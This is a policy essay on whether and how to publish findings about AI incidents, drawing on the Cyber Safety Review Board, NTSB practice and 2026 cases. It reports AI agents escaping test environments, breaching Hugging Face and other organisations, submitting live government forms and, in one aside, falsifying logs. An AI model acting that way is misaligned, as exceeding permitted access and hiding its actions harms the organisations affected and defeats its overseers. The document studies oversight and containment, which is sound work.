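| Full independent public report | Anyone | The findings against the published evidence and the company's earlier statements | Specific passages that the investigator has removed |

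A more public account of an incident can be less informative. A confidential report may name the server an agent broke through, while a public summary of the same event might say only that "an agent exceeded its permissions".

If OpenAI had told only the government about the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic would probably not have searched its records that week. A private warning to other developers could have prompted the same search, but Hugging Face's customers would have learned nothing from it. An annual summary would have come too late to help anyone that summer. OpenAI's own post came soon enough to be useful. A full independent report would have taken longest, but it could have explained why on-call staff let the hacking test continue.

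The right level of disclosure depends on what the information is for. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers who want to harmonise cyber reporting should tie it to public policy purposes. Stopping an attack under way requires alerting a few people quickly, but anyone deciding whether to trust a company's AI agents with patient records needs evidence selected by someone other than the company.

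### The exchange among developers

The main channel between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and in March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange safety information.

Slides from NIST's May workshop list three kinds of information that members may share:

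- vulnerabilities and weaknesses, meaning flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as a jailbreak or poisoned training data;
- threats, such as the methods attackers use to steal or manipulate a model;
- capabilities of concern, such as skill at hacking or at helping someone build a biological weapon.

The Forum plays no part in mandatory incident reporting. The slides also warn against information-sharing schemes that "inadvertently trigger reporting obligations". This concern is fair, because if every message to the Forum counted as legal notice of an incident, lawyers would have to review each one and engineers would send fewer.

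The three categories fit attacks on models better than they fit control incidents. A route by which agents reach the internet might count as a weakness. The fact that staff saw an alert and let the test run is much harder to classify, although it may be the more useful warning. Membership is also limited. xAI, which signed the White House accord, was not among the companies that made the 2025 agreement, and the businesses whose systems agents break into are not members.

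The summer of 2026 tested the Forum's exchange, because OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to it. Members may have sent warnings through the Forum alongside OpenAI's public statement, but outsiders cannot know. An inspector general measured the decline of the government's exchange of cyber threat data, but no public auditor is responsible for checking whether the Forum's members share anything important.

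### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The closest American precedent for public findings on AI incidents comes from cybersecurity. In May 2021, President Biden signed an executive order directing the Department of Homeland Security to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, which the department launched in February 2022. The board was based on the NTSB but was a much lighter organisation.

The Review Board began with 15 members from agencies such as the FBI and the NSA and from companies such as Google and Verizon. Robert Silvers, a senior Homeland Security official, was chair, and Heather Adkins of Google was deputy chair. The members worked part-time alongside their other jobs. The Review Board had no subpoena power, because a president can't grant that by executive order, so it could only ask companies for documents and interviews. In 2023 the department asked Congress to make the Review Board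 permanent and let it issue subpoenas, but Congress did not pass a law to do so.

Its first review concerned Log4j, free software that a huge number of programs use to keep logs. In December 2021 the public learned of a flaw that let an attacker take over a computer by getting it to log a particular line of text. The Review Board gathered information from about 80 organisations and reported in July 2022. It warned that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. It also found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts expected, and that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours responding to it.

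Log4j was an easy case for the Review Board, which had no legal powers, because volunteers maintained the software and no large company had much reason to withhold evidence. Biden's order had told the board to start with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian intelligence broke into the networks of several federal agencies, but the board never published a review of that hack.

### What Microsoft said and what the Review Board found

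The review of Microsoft was much tougher. In June 2023 the State Department noticed that someone was reading its email. Its staff had built an alert using logs that recorded access to individual messages, which came with a premium Microsoft licence the department had paid for. The intruders belonged to a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China. They had entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to Beijing. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

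The group had obtained one of the keys Microsoft's services use to sign tokens, which are digital passes showing that a user has logged in. Anyone who holds such a key can forge tokens for other users. This 2016 key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let tokens signed with it open government and business mailboxes too.

Microsoft announced the intrusion in July 2023 and on 6 September published what it presented as the results of its technical investigation. According to this account, a system crashed in April 2021, a file recording the crash wrongly included the key, and the hackers later reached the file through an engineer's account. Microsoft called this the most probable explanation and acknowledged that it no longer had logs to prove the theft. Most readers would still have concluded that the company knew roughly how it had lost the key.

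Microsoft had never found a crash file with the key in it. It told the Review Board in November that the September post was inaccurate but left the post uncorrected until 12 March 2024. By then the Review Board was finishing its work and had repeatedly asked about a correction.

In its report, released on 2 April 2024, the Review Board told the public that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. The company had considered 46 hypotheses, including an adversary with a quantum computer. The Board also explained why a key from 2016 still worked in 2023. Microsoft had been replacing its consumer keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys, so nobody noticed that this one should have been retired.

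The Review Board then compared Microsoft's practices with those of Amazon, Google and Oracle, and found that the other companies used safeguards Microsoft lacked. No company could have published that comparison credibly, because it would have been judging its own competitors. The Review Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate".

The report made 25 recommendations. It recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a plan and timetable for security reforms, and consider holding back new features until security had improved. It also recommended that all cloud companies include basic security logs in their standard service. That recommendation came directly from the case, because a customer without the State Department's expensive licence could not have detected the intrusion in the same way.

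Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report and would act on the 16 recommendations that applied to it. Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. By September 2024 it said it had automated the replacement of its signing keys and moved them into specialised hardware. Some of Microsoft's security changes were not due to the report. The company had promised free logs in July 2023, under pressure from CISA, and started its broader security programme that November, while the review was still under way.

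Microsoft corrected its post four months after privately admitting the error and three weeks before the Review Board published its findings. By then, an official account that would contradict the post was almost ready. Because the correction came before publication, someone could credit private questioning for it, but a confidential reviewer could have asked the same questions with much less effect.

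Subpoenas would not have revealed how the key was lost, because the logs no longer existed. They would still matter when a company does not cooperate voluntarily. Microsoft did, but an AI developer might not, as Anthropic's response to Congress's request for its logs suggests.

### Conflicts of interest and the dismissal of the members

People who understand cloud security well tend to work for companies that sell it. Adkins recused herself from the Microsoft review because her employer, Google, competes with Microsoft. Dmitri Alperovitch, who had co-founded CrowdStrike and since left it, took over as acting deputy chair. Her recusal did not remove all the awkwardness, because the report compared Microsoft's practices unfavorably with those of Google and other companies, and within weeks Google was citing the findings to win over Microsoft's customers.

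At a Senate hearing in January 2024, witnesses criticised the use of part-time members with outside interests and called for a more independent body. The government members also had conflicts, because they came from agencies that buy Microsoft's products and are responsible for preventing such attacks, and their chair worked for the department that contains CISA.

An AI board would find this even harder, because very few people have run frontier models and most of them work for a few rival companies. If the board hired outside specialists, publishing their employers and financial interests with the findings would let readers judge the remaining conflicts.

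In January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term, Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Review Board, saying it wanted to end a misuse of resources. Murray called the move risky in *Trump has fired a major cyber security investigations body*. The Review Board had been examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American phone networks, and its findings have never been published.

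A clear loss from the Review Board dismissals is that nobody has officially explained Salt Typhoon to the companies and customers it affected. In the partisan article *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board*, Puri (2026) blames the dismissals for leaving the country vulnerable to later attacks. That claim is hard to support, since the Board studied attacks long after they happened and did not defend any networks.

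The Review Board was still inactive in November 2026, and members of Congress have proposed replacements. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey's bill would create a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at companies such as OpenAI. The bipartisan proposal that DiMolfetta reported in November comes with other measures, including safeguards for the government's own AI agents. Whichever version advances, the law should require the board to publish its findings. The Review Board's history shows how easily a department can end an unfinished inquiry when the board conducting it exists only by executive order.

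### What existing texts say about publication

Rep. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act focuses mostly on keeping reports confidential. The U.S. House text exempts everything developers submit from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It also blocks release under state and local records laws. The Secretary of Commerce must write procedures to protect sensitive information. The bill does not require the Secretary, or the congressional leaders who hear about some reports, to tell the public anything.

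The bill doesn't clearly forbid publication, however. It protects against "unauthorized" disclosure, which implies that the Secretary could authorize some. Another clause lets agencies use the information to prevent a risk to public safety, and a public warning would seem to qualify. But a separate federal law makes it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets without legal authority, so an official who is unsure what the law allows will probably say nothing. Congress could solve this with a short clause that requires the Secretary to publish a summary of each serious incident and protects officials who follow the procedure.

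California's SB 53 requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services to report each year, from 1 January 2027, to the legislature and the governor on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The information must be anonymised and aggregated, and must not compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

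The first summary may contain little because few events meet the state's definition of an incident. Even if the state received two reports, it would struggle to combine them into a summary that was both anonymous and useful. Annual statistics work for car crashes because crashes are so common. For frontier AI, readers would learn more from a paragraph on each event, even if they could guess which company it described.

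The EU's AI Act places reports of serious incidents under a duty of confidentiality and does not require the AI Office to publish an account of each incident. Members of the public can request documents under general EU law, but officials can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless a stronger public interest favours release. Although the AI Office judged OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach insufficient, the Act does not require it to tell the public what was missing.

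Of these texts, only the October guide from NIST, NSA and CISA asks developers to disclose the same incident at several levels of openness. Practices 8 to 10 list affected parties first, then the government, then the public. This order is sensible because a victim may need to change its passwords before the public hears about the breach. The guide also asks developers to create a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them.

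Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, says that the guide leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The guide at least mentions victims, unlike Moran's bill. But all three practices are voluntary, and the agencies add that some may apply only to more severe incidents, so a victim still depends on the developer to decide that the event was serious enough to mention.

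Courts sometimes make facts public when agencies don't, but they seem unlikely to do so often with AI incidents. Fischer and Presta point out that the main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted without instruction. A victim could sue for negligence instead, though companies often settle such cases before trial and keep the terms private.

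### The costs of publishing

The most obvious danger is that a report teaches someone how to repeat an attack. Within hours of the Log4j flaw becoming public, attackers began searching the internet for vulnerable machines. The Review Board's report caused no such problem, because it came seven months later and focused on how organisations had responded.

Some AI weaknesses are harder to handle because no complete repair exists. A company can fix a badly configured server in a day, but a jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and training a model to resist one version may not stop the next. So publishing the exact text of such an attack could remain risky for a long time.

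Publication could also affect future models. Developers train them on text from the web, so a detailed transcript of an agent falsifying its logs might end up in a later model's training data. In 2025 Anthropic researchers found that training a model on invented documents about reward hacking could make it hack rewards more or less often, depending on what the documents said. Nobody has shown that a few real incident reports would have a noticeable effect. Investigators could easily reduce the risk by putting a standard marker in published transcripts so that developers can filter them out.

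A report may expose information that belongs to other people. The records of a hospital breach would include patients' details, and a company's network diagrams could help future attackers. Trade secrets are less of an obstacle, since other companies can learn that Microsoft stopped replacing its keys without learning how to copy its email service.

The effect on candour is harder to judge. A company that cooperates voluntarily and then reads in an official report that its security culture is inadequate may be less helpful next time, and other companies will notice. Microsoft's public acceptance of the recommendations suggests the damage can be limited, but it is a single case and the company was already under heavy political pressure. Subpoenas would help investigators obtain documents more than testimony, because an engineer who remembers why an alarm seemed unimportant can easily claim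 to have forgotten.

Early accounts also contain mistakes, and an official source makes them more convincing. In November 2011 an Illinois intelligence centre reported that hackers using a Russian internet address had broken into a water utility and destroyed a pump. The report leaked and made national news. Federal investigators found no evidence of an attack. A contractor on holiday in Russia had logged in at the utility's request. The report was not meant for the public, and its confidentiality kept outsiders from checking the claim before it leaked but did not stop the error from spreading.

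Microsoft's crash-file theory shows the same danger in company publications, but here outsiders lacked the records to disprove it. Microsoft left the statement up for four months after learning it was wrong, which is far too long. Early publication is safer when the author separates established facts from hypotheses and corrects errors in the same place and as prominently as the original claim.

### Delay, redaction and a confidential annex

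Most of these costs are reasons to publish later or to leave something out, and few of them justify publishing nothing.

A delay in publication should have an end date. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on cyber incidents is a useful model. A listed company can postpone its public filing if the attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the attorney general must renew it for it to continue. An AI law could likewise require the investigator to publish on a fixed date unless an official outside the developer identifies a specific danger and approves an extension in writing.

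Redaction works best when readers can see it. The British parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee prints asterisks where it has removed secret material, so readers know that a passage is incomplete. A short reason beside each gap, such as "unrepaired flaw" or "patient data", would also help. Investigators can also publish excerpts. The NTSB, for example, cannot legally release the sound recording from a cockpit, but it can publish the relevant parts of a transcript. Someone investigating an AI incident could similarly publish the steps of an agent's run that explain the incident and leave out the customer's documents that the agent was reading.

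A confidential annex can hold details that some specialists need but the public doesn't. In cybersecurity, the Traffic Light Protocol labels documents by how widely they may be shared. Red restricts a document to named recipients, amber and green allow progressively wider sharing, and clear means that anyone may have it. The October guide is marked clear. An investigator could issue a public report marked clear and an amber annex for security staff at other developers.

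For the Hugging Face breach, the public report would include the dates, the warnings since May, the reasons staff gave for letting the test continue, and the decision to resume testing on 7 July. Once OpenAI and any supplier had fixed the flaw, the report would also include the technical description of how agents reached the internet. Working attack code and the contents of Hugging Face's private files could stay in the annex permanently.

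Everything embarrassing may gradually end up in the annex. A good safeguard is to require the public report to include enough evidence to support its conclusions. If an investigator finds that managers ignored a warning, a reader should be able to see what the warning said and when the managers received it. The investigator should decide what to publish after hearing the developer's objections, because a developer will see the risks of publishing its own mistakes more easily than the benefits.

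An annex also doesn't help people who don't know they need it. CyberScoop reports that agents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. Experts told the publication that the companies' test environments lacked outside monitoring and strong technical controls. Many smaller firms also test agents, but they won't be on any distribution list. A public statement of the common cause could reach them without explaining how to exploit it.

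### When private disclosure is better

Private disclosure is the right first step while an agent or attacker may still be inside someone's systems. The victim needs the technical details immediately, and a public announcement could attract other intruders before the victim has fixed the vulnerability. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was right to contact the agency privately but did so far too late.

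The same applies to a flaw that several developers share and have not yet fixed. A message through the Forum could reach its members within hours, but someone would also need to warn developers outside it. Officials may need secrecy for longer after someone steals model weights, since the thieves could learn from publicity what investigators know.

Some information should probably never become public. If a test shows that a model can guide an amateur through a missing step in making a biological weapon, the government and other developers need the details, but a public report should say only that the test found a dangerous capability and how the company responded. Someone outside the company should still confirm that description, because a vague warning about dangerous capabilities can also advertise the model.

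Routine near misses don't need individual public reports either. Most would interest only specialists, and investigating, checking and redacting each one would take staff away from serious cases. Developers could report them privately, and officials could publish the patterns every few months.

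## How findings change industry practice, and how quickly

A public finding prevents future incidents only if somebody changes a system because of it. Murdick and Vogel (2025), in *AI needs the equivalent of the ‘black box’ in aviation*, expect incident reporting to turn AI failures into "industry-wide improvements rather than just isolated problems". Aviation, their main example, became much safer over the decades in which investigators published their findings. But engines, cockpit instruments, training and regulation also improved during that time, so we can't tell from the long-run record how much of the gain came from the reports.

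### From a finding to a fix

On 4 September 2022 a de Havilland Otter seaplane dived into the water near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people on board. A small lock ring was missing from the mechanism that adjusts the tail, so a nut unscrewed in flight and the pilot lost control. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* describes what followed, which shows the usual path from a finding to a fix:

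1. Recommendation. In 2023 the Board asked the manufacturer for three specific changes.
2. Reply. The recipient tells the Board what it intends to do. Federal law gives the Department of Transportation 90 days to answer, but a private company doesn't have to answer at all.
3. Standard or test. The manufacturer rewrote its maintenance manual. Mechanics must now fit a new ring whenever they take the mechanism apart, and the manual explains how to check the assembly.
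4. Adoption. Mechanics have to follow the new manual. The manufacturer also warned every operator about unapproved seals that could make the part harder to assemble correctly.
5. Check. The Board reviewed the changes and closed the three recommendations on 15 April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash.

The Board's check established that the manufacturer had changed the manual. It did not establish that every mechanic follows it.

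For AI, the third step could often be an automatic check. A small program could try to reach an outside address before each test and cancel the test if it connects, which would have caught the open connection in Anthropic's hacking tests. Any developer could adopt this check within days, and an auditor could verify that it works by opening a connection on purpose.

The FAA acted to protect passengers on other Otters before 2026. About two months after the crash, it issued an airworthiness directive ordering operators to inspect the part. A directive is a binding rule that specifies the aircraft, the work and the deadline, and nobody may legally fly an aircraft that does not comply. The FAA can issue one without the usual public comment if the danger is urgent, as it did when it grounded similar Boeing 737s the day after the Alaska Airlines accident.

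The Board can only make recommendations, so how quickly a problem is fixed depends heavily on whether a regulator or manufacturer agrees with them. The FAA can order fixes to aircraft, but no federal agency has a comparable power over frontier models or how developers test them. Such a power would be useful in a narrow emergency, such as a flaw that lets agents out of a widely used test environment. It would also be risky if the agency didn't understand the systems well. FAA engineers, by contrast, write directives for aircraft that the FAA has already examined and certified.

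### How aviation tracks its recommendations

The Board keeps a public database of its recommendations and its correspondence with recipients. It marks each recommendation open or closed and grades the recipient's response, for example as acceptable, unacceptable or an acceptable alternative. A company or agency can refuse a recommendation, but the public can see the refusal and the reason given.

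The NTSB's reported acceptance rates are high. Its *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists a rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008, so steady that it is probably cumulative. According to Pimentel, the FAA estimates that about 80% of the time it agrees with the Board on what to do. For 2025, the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* counts 113 recommendations closed as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable. The Board's website has lower counts for the same year, 67 and 9, but in both sources about nine in ten were closed as acceptable.

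However, counting only closed recommendations leaves out those that nobody has acted on yet. Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations Through Content and Sentiment*, followed all 187 aviation recommendations that the Board issued from 2015 to 2019. By the end of January 2025, at least five years after issue, 69 were still open. The Board had closed 80 after action it found acceptable and 29 after action it found unacceptable, and it had reconsidered or dropped the other nine. So only 43% had led to a completed fix that satisfied the Board.

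Two-thirds of the closed recommendations took more than 958 days to close, or about two years and seven months. This somewhat overstates how long the fixes took, because a recommendation can stay open well after the fix is made. In one urgent case, the Board asked the FAA to stop open-door flights that used harnesses passengers could not quickly release. The FAA banned them three days later, but the Board took 129 days to close the recommendation.

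A regulator can refuse a safety recommendation for years. After a charter jet crashed in Akron, Ohio, in 2015, the Board issued Recommendation A-16-34, which asked the FAA to require flight data recorders on charter and air taxi aircraft. The FAA still had not done so nearly a decade later, when *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, examined the case. The paper counts at least 19 deaths in later crashes that led the Board to repeat its concerns, including the 2020 helicopter crash that killed Kobe Bryant and eight others. Recorders would not necessarily have saved those people, since they are mainly used to identify pilots' unsafe habits before a crash and to explain a crash afterwards.

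Cost is a major reason for such delays. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told Featherston and colleagues that the agency must weigh the costs and benefits of a new rule, while the Board is free to recommend whatever it thinks is safest. This is a fair defence, since some recommendations would cost a great deal for each life saved. But a formal cost-benefit calculation needs an estimate of how many accidents the rule would prevent, and nobody would have one for a new kind of AI failure.

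Whether recommendations change practice depends as much on who receives them as on the quality of the investigation. Trains' *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites an analysis that found the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only five of 81 recommendations from the same Board.

An AI investigator could cheaply set up a similar public database. It should probably require companies to reply to its recommendations within 30 days, because models change faster than aircraft, and to give written reasons for any refusal. GovAI also wants officials to ensure that lessons reach the whole industry, since other companies could ignore a recommendation addressed only to the company that had the incident. EU rules do not routinely require developers to share lessons that widely.

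### Studies of airlines and rocket launches

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) examined whether organisations learn from failures, using data on 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997. The researchers used the Board's public records to sort the causes of 1,346 accidents and incidents into 23 categories, then tested whether an airline's recent history predicted its later rate of accidents and incidents. They adjusted for the airline's size, age and profits, the number and severity of its earlier events, and the experience of the whole industry.

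Airlines that had already had more accidents and incidents later had slightly lower rates of them, but the variety of causes mattered more. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of causes within single events was associated with 0.88 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, against an average of about four. For variety across an airline's different events, the associated reduction was 1.66.

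Haunschild and Sullivan think that when an airline's accidents have varied causes, the airline looks beyond the pilot who made the last mistake. An executive told them about an airline that had two apparently unrelated accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without removing ice, and in the other, a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines. Both had been hurrying because the airline put great weight on leaving on time. An investigator of AI incidents could look for the same kind of link between, for example, a test that staff failed to stop and an environment that nobody had checked.

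Varied experience mainly helped airlines that flew few types of aircraft. The large carriers seemed to learn from the rest of the industry instead, because their rates fell as the industry as a whole flew more miles. The result for large carriers is the most relevant to AI, because frontier developers probably resemble them more, but it is also the weakest. Total miles flown rose steadily over the period while technology improved and regulation became stricter, and the study cannot separate the effects of these trends from learning about other airlines' accidents. Every airline in the study also had access to the same public findings, so there was no comparison group without them.

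In *Failing to learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) examined orbital launches worldwide from 1957 to 2004 and found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that knowledge from failures faded more slowly. This supports investigating failures seriously, but it is much weaker evidence for publishing the results, because they measured the effect of experiencing failure, not the effect of official reports. A failed launch also tends to bring a pause, a redesign and extra money, any of which could improve the next rocket.

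Launch failures are also "high profile and hard to conceal" (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). But an AI agent's escape can go unnoticed in a log for months. Even if AI developers learn as well from the failures they know about as launch organizations do, they could learn much less overall.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team is closer to a test of whether organised learning from accidents makes flying safer. The FAA and the industry set it up in the late 1990s to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% within ten years. Its members analyse past accidents, choose the fixes likely to save the most lives, agree to adopt them and track whether they have done so. The team reports that the risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

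The team deserves only part of the credit for this impressive record. During those years, the FAA also required one of the team's fixes, cockpit systems that warn pilots about approaching terrain. Airlines were retiring older aircraft too, and the mid-1990s had been unusually bad years, so some improvement was likely anyway. The practice most worth copying in AI is that the team's members agree on a short list of fixes and then check one another's progress. The Frontier Model Forum's members could start doing this without a new law.

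### What happens when a government lists a flaw

Cybersecurity has better data, because researchers can check from outside whether many organisations have fixed a particular flaw. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a directive issued in 2021, created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of software flaws that attackers are using. Federal civilian agencies must fix each listed flaw by a deadline. Many other organisations use the list to decide what to fix first, though they are not required to.

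Bitsight's *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) found that the median time to fix a flaw listed in the catalog was 174 days, compared with 621 days for an unlisted one, as The Record reported. The security company drew on data from 1.4 million organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate*.

The listing did not cause the whole difference. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* explains that CISA lists a flaw only if attackers have used it and a remedy exists, and both would make a security team hurry anyway. Comparing flaws of similar severity removes some of this problem. Organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones, but they fixed medium-severity flaws at almost the same speed whether or not they were listed. Severity scores don't show whether attackers are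 using a flaw, though, so the 2.6 figure probably still overstates the effect of listing.

A binding deadline seems to help further. Federal agencies, which must meet CISA's deadlines, were 63% more likely to do so than other organisations, which met them 40% of the time, according to SC Media. Agencies also get help from CISA that most companies don't, so the deadline may not explain the whole gap.

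The list may be becoming somewhat less effective as the workload grows. Tenable (2026) found a significant increase in the number of listed flaws that organisations had to fix. The security company Qualys analysed more than a billion repair records from 10,000 organisations over four years. According to daily.dev's summary of the results, security teams closed 6.5 times as many repair tickets, yet the share of critical listed flaws still open after a week rose from 56% to 63%. On average, attackers began using a flaw a week before a fix was available.

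This is the best evidence here that publication speeds up repairs, and it shows that publication works when each entry names a specific flaw with a known remedy and a date, as in the catalogue. An entry such as "Agents may exceed their permissions" would work much less well, because a security team would not know what to change. The Qualys figures are a reason to keep a similar list for AI short.

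### Many reports and little change in healthcare

Hospitals have collected a great many incident reports, with disappointing results. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published a study of 293 cases in which hospital care had harmed Medicare patients. Staff had entered only 40 of them, or 14%, into their hospitals' reporting systems. The hospitals investigated 28 of those and changed a policy or practice after five.

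Publishing warnings may not be enough either. England's health service ran a national reporting system that came to receive about two million reports a year. In 2005 officials warned hospitals that staff sometimes put a feeding tube into a patient's lung instead of the stomach, and explained how to check. They issued further alerts in 2011, 2013 and 2016. The 2016 alert reported 95 such cases since September 2011, and 32 of the patients had died. Hospitals used more than three million tubes in that time, so the mistake was rare, but the warnings hadn't eliminated it.

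The alerts left the main weakness in place, because safety still depended on busy staff reading an X-ray or testing fluid correctly every time. A design that makes the mistake impossible is usually more reliable than a reminder to be careful. For AI agents, blocking a test system's internet connection should work better than telling staff to watch for escapes.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that broad or ambiguous reporting duties can also overwhelm a system with poor data, which fits the hospital evidence well. An AI incident-reporting system that accepts brief reports of lesser events should therefore have its analysts focus on a few of them.

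*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* therefore treats what happens after a report as a separate part of the design. Lawmakers who funded a portal for reports but no analysts or follow-up would repeat the hospitals' mistake.

### An illustration of what delay costs

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much the date of publication could matter. Suppose one of k developers has an incident. The other k − 1 have the same weakness, and each suffers the same failure at a constant monthly rate r. An investigator publishes a fix after T months. A share a of the other developers adopts it immediately, and the rest never do. We count how many of the other k − 1 have the failure within H months of the first incident.

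A developer that adopts the fix is exposed for T months, so its chance of avoiding the failure is exp(−rT). A developer that ignores the fix is exposed for all H months, and its chance is exp(−rH). The expected number of repeats elsewhere is therefore:

(k − 1)[1 − a exp(−rT) − (1 − a) exp(−rH)]

The table uses six developers, a period of 12 months and an adoption share of 80%.

| Publication after | Expected repeats if r = 0.1 a month | Expected repeats if r = 0.01 a month |
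|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 0.15 |
| 6 months | 2.5 | 0.35 |
| 12 months | 3.5 | 0.57 |

Publishing after 12 months prevents no repeats within the year, so the last row is the same as having no sharing. For the common failure, publishing after one month instead of six prevents about 1.4 more repeats. Raising the share of developers who adopt the findings of a six-month report from 80% to 100% would prevent only about 0.2 more. Delay matters much less for the rare failure, so investigators can take longer over it.

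An early notice can be worthwhile even if most developers don't follow it. With the higher failure rate, a bulletin after one month that a third of developers follow prevents about as many repeats as a full report after six months that 80% follow. If both are published, and half the developers act on the bulletin after one month and another 30% act on the full report at six months, the expected number of repeats falls from 2.5 to 1.6.

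The model assumes that failures at different companies are independent, but developers that use the same software or the same outside test builder could all fail in the same week. It assumes a constant rate, although more capable agents may find a weakness sooner. It also assumes that the fix works equally well for everyone and that everyone adopts it immediately. If adopters need five months to apply a fix published after one month, the expected number of repeats is 2.5 again. A delay of that length is realistic, given that organisations typically took 174 days to fix a flaw in CISA's catalogue.

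The events of 2026 only partly fit the model. OpenAI's July statement helped Anthropic discover its own intrusions sooner but came too late to prevent them. Anthropic then quickly changed its hacking tests, but the changes were too narrow to stop the visa applications in August.

### Early bulletins and later reports

An investigator should publish in two stages. A bulletin, perhaps two weeks after the incident is first reported, would name the control that failed, explain how to search old records for the same failure and suggest a temporary precaution. The full report could follow about six months later, explaining the causes and recommending permanent changes.

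A bulletin will sometimes be wrong, and a hasty fix can create a new problem. That risk is small when the precaution is easy to reverse, such as disconnecting a test from the internet for a week. Retraining a model takes longer and can have side effects, so advice to retrain should usually wait for the full report.

Transport investigators already work partly this way. The NTSB counted 356 safety actions in 2025, including steps that companies took while investigations were still open. After a light rail vehicle overshot its stop in Norristown, Pennsylvania, in May 2025, the operator cut the approach speed at the ends of its lines from 15 to 5 miles per hour. It also installed devices that automatically brake a train about to run past the platform. The NTSB did not plan to publish its report until April 2026.

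In January 2025, a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The Board's recommendations drew both fast and slow responses. It issued urgent recommendations in March 2025, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. Its final report, in January 2026, made 50 recommendations. Six months later, Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, complained that the country was no closer to fixing many of the serious gaps, though she credited Congress with significant steps.

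The urgent recommendations were narrower, and officials were under enormous public pressure in the weeks after the crash, so this case doesn't show that early advice is always easier to adopt. But an AI investigator would have the same opportunity to get early recommendations adopted, because developers and politicians pay most attention just after an incident.

### Where aviation is a poor guide

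The Otter first flew in 1951, so a better maintenance manual can protect its passengers for decades. But AI developers replace their models within months, and the next model may not include an improvement that an investigator recommended for the last one.

Investigators should therefore look first for fixes outside the model. A gateway that blocks an agent from submitting forms on live government websites can be used with any model, and so can a rule requiring on-call staff to stop a test after an unexplained connection. These fixes can still fail later, since a more capable agent may get past a gateway that stopped its predecessor. Developers should rerun the relevant tests on each new model and after any major change to its tools.

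Fixes are harder to transfer between AI companies than between airlines. Airlines that fly the same type of Boeing can follow the same instructions, but OpenAI and Anthropic have different models, software and internal networks. The ChatGPT instructions and software that restrained OpenAI's models might not restrain Claude. Recommendations should therefore state the result a control must achieve and let each developer show how its system achieves it.

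AI has some advantages over aviation in acting on findings, too. A developer can update every copy of a model it hosts within hours, whereas mechanics have to work on aircraft one at a time. The developer can also test a proposed fix in thousands of simulated runs before relying on it. The slowest step may be getting a company to accept that another company's failure applies to its own systems.

### What would show that developers are learning

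The number of AI incident reports, like the number of pilots' reports to NASA, is a poor measure of safety. A sudden fall could mean that there are fewer incidents or that developers have stopped looking for them.

A better measure is the share of new incidents whose main cause already appears in a published bulletin. If developers are learning, those causes should become less common, even as new ones appear. Investigators should decide what counts as the same cause before they see the results, or a company could describe every repeat as something new.

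Calculating the rate of repeats also requires a denominator. Haunschild and Sullivan could divide accidents and incidents by departures, but nobody publishes a comparable count of agent runs. Developers could report how many runs they made and how long the runs lasted, as well as how many they searched. An auditor could also plant a few harmless simulated escapes in the logs and record how many the company's monitoring finds. A fall in recorded incidents is much stronger evidence of improvement if monitoring catches nine in ten than if it catches two in ten.

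Tests built from past incidents would give quicker feedback. An auditor could run them on each new model and publish the pass rate. Developers might train their models to pass those exact tests, so the auditor should keep some versions secret and change the details, for example by replacing a visa form with a fishing licence application.

With only a handful of developers, changes in the number of repeat incidents will be hard to interpret for years. If the industry normally had five a year, it would have two or fewer in about one year in eight by chance. Response times would provide more data sooner. For every bulletin, an official could record how long each developer took to search its records, reply, apply a fix and pass an outside check. Ten bulletins a year, each sent to five other developers, would produce 50 measurements of each step, enough to see which companies are slow and at which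 steps.
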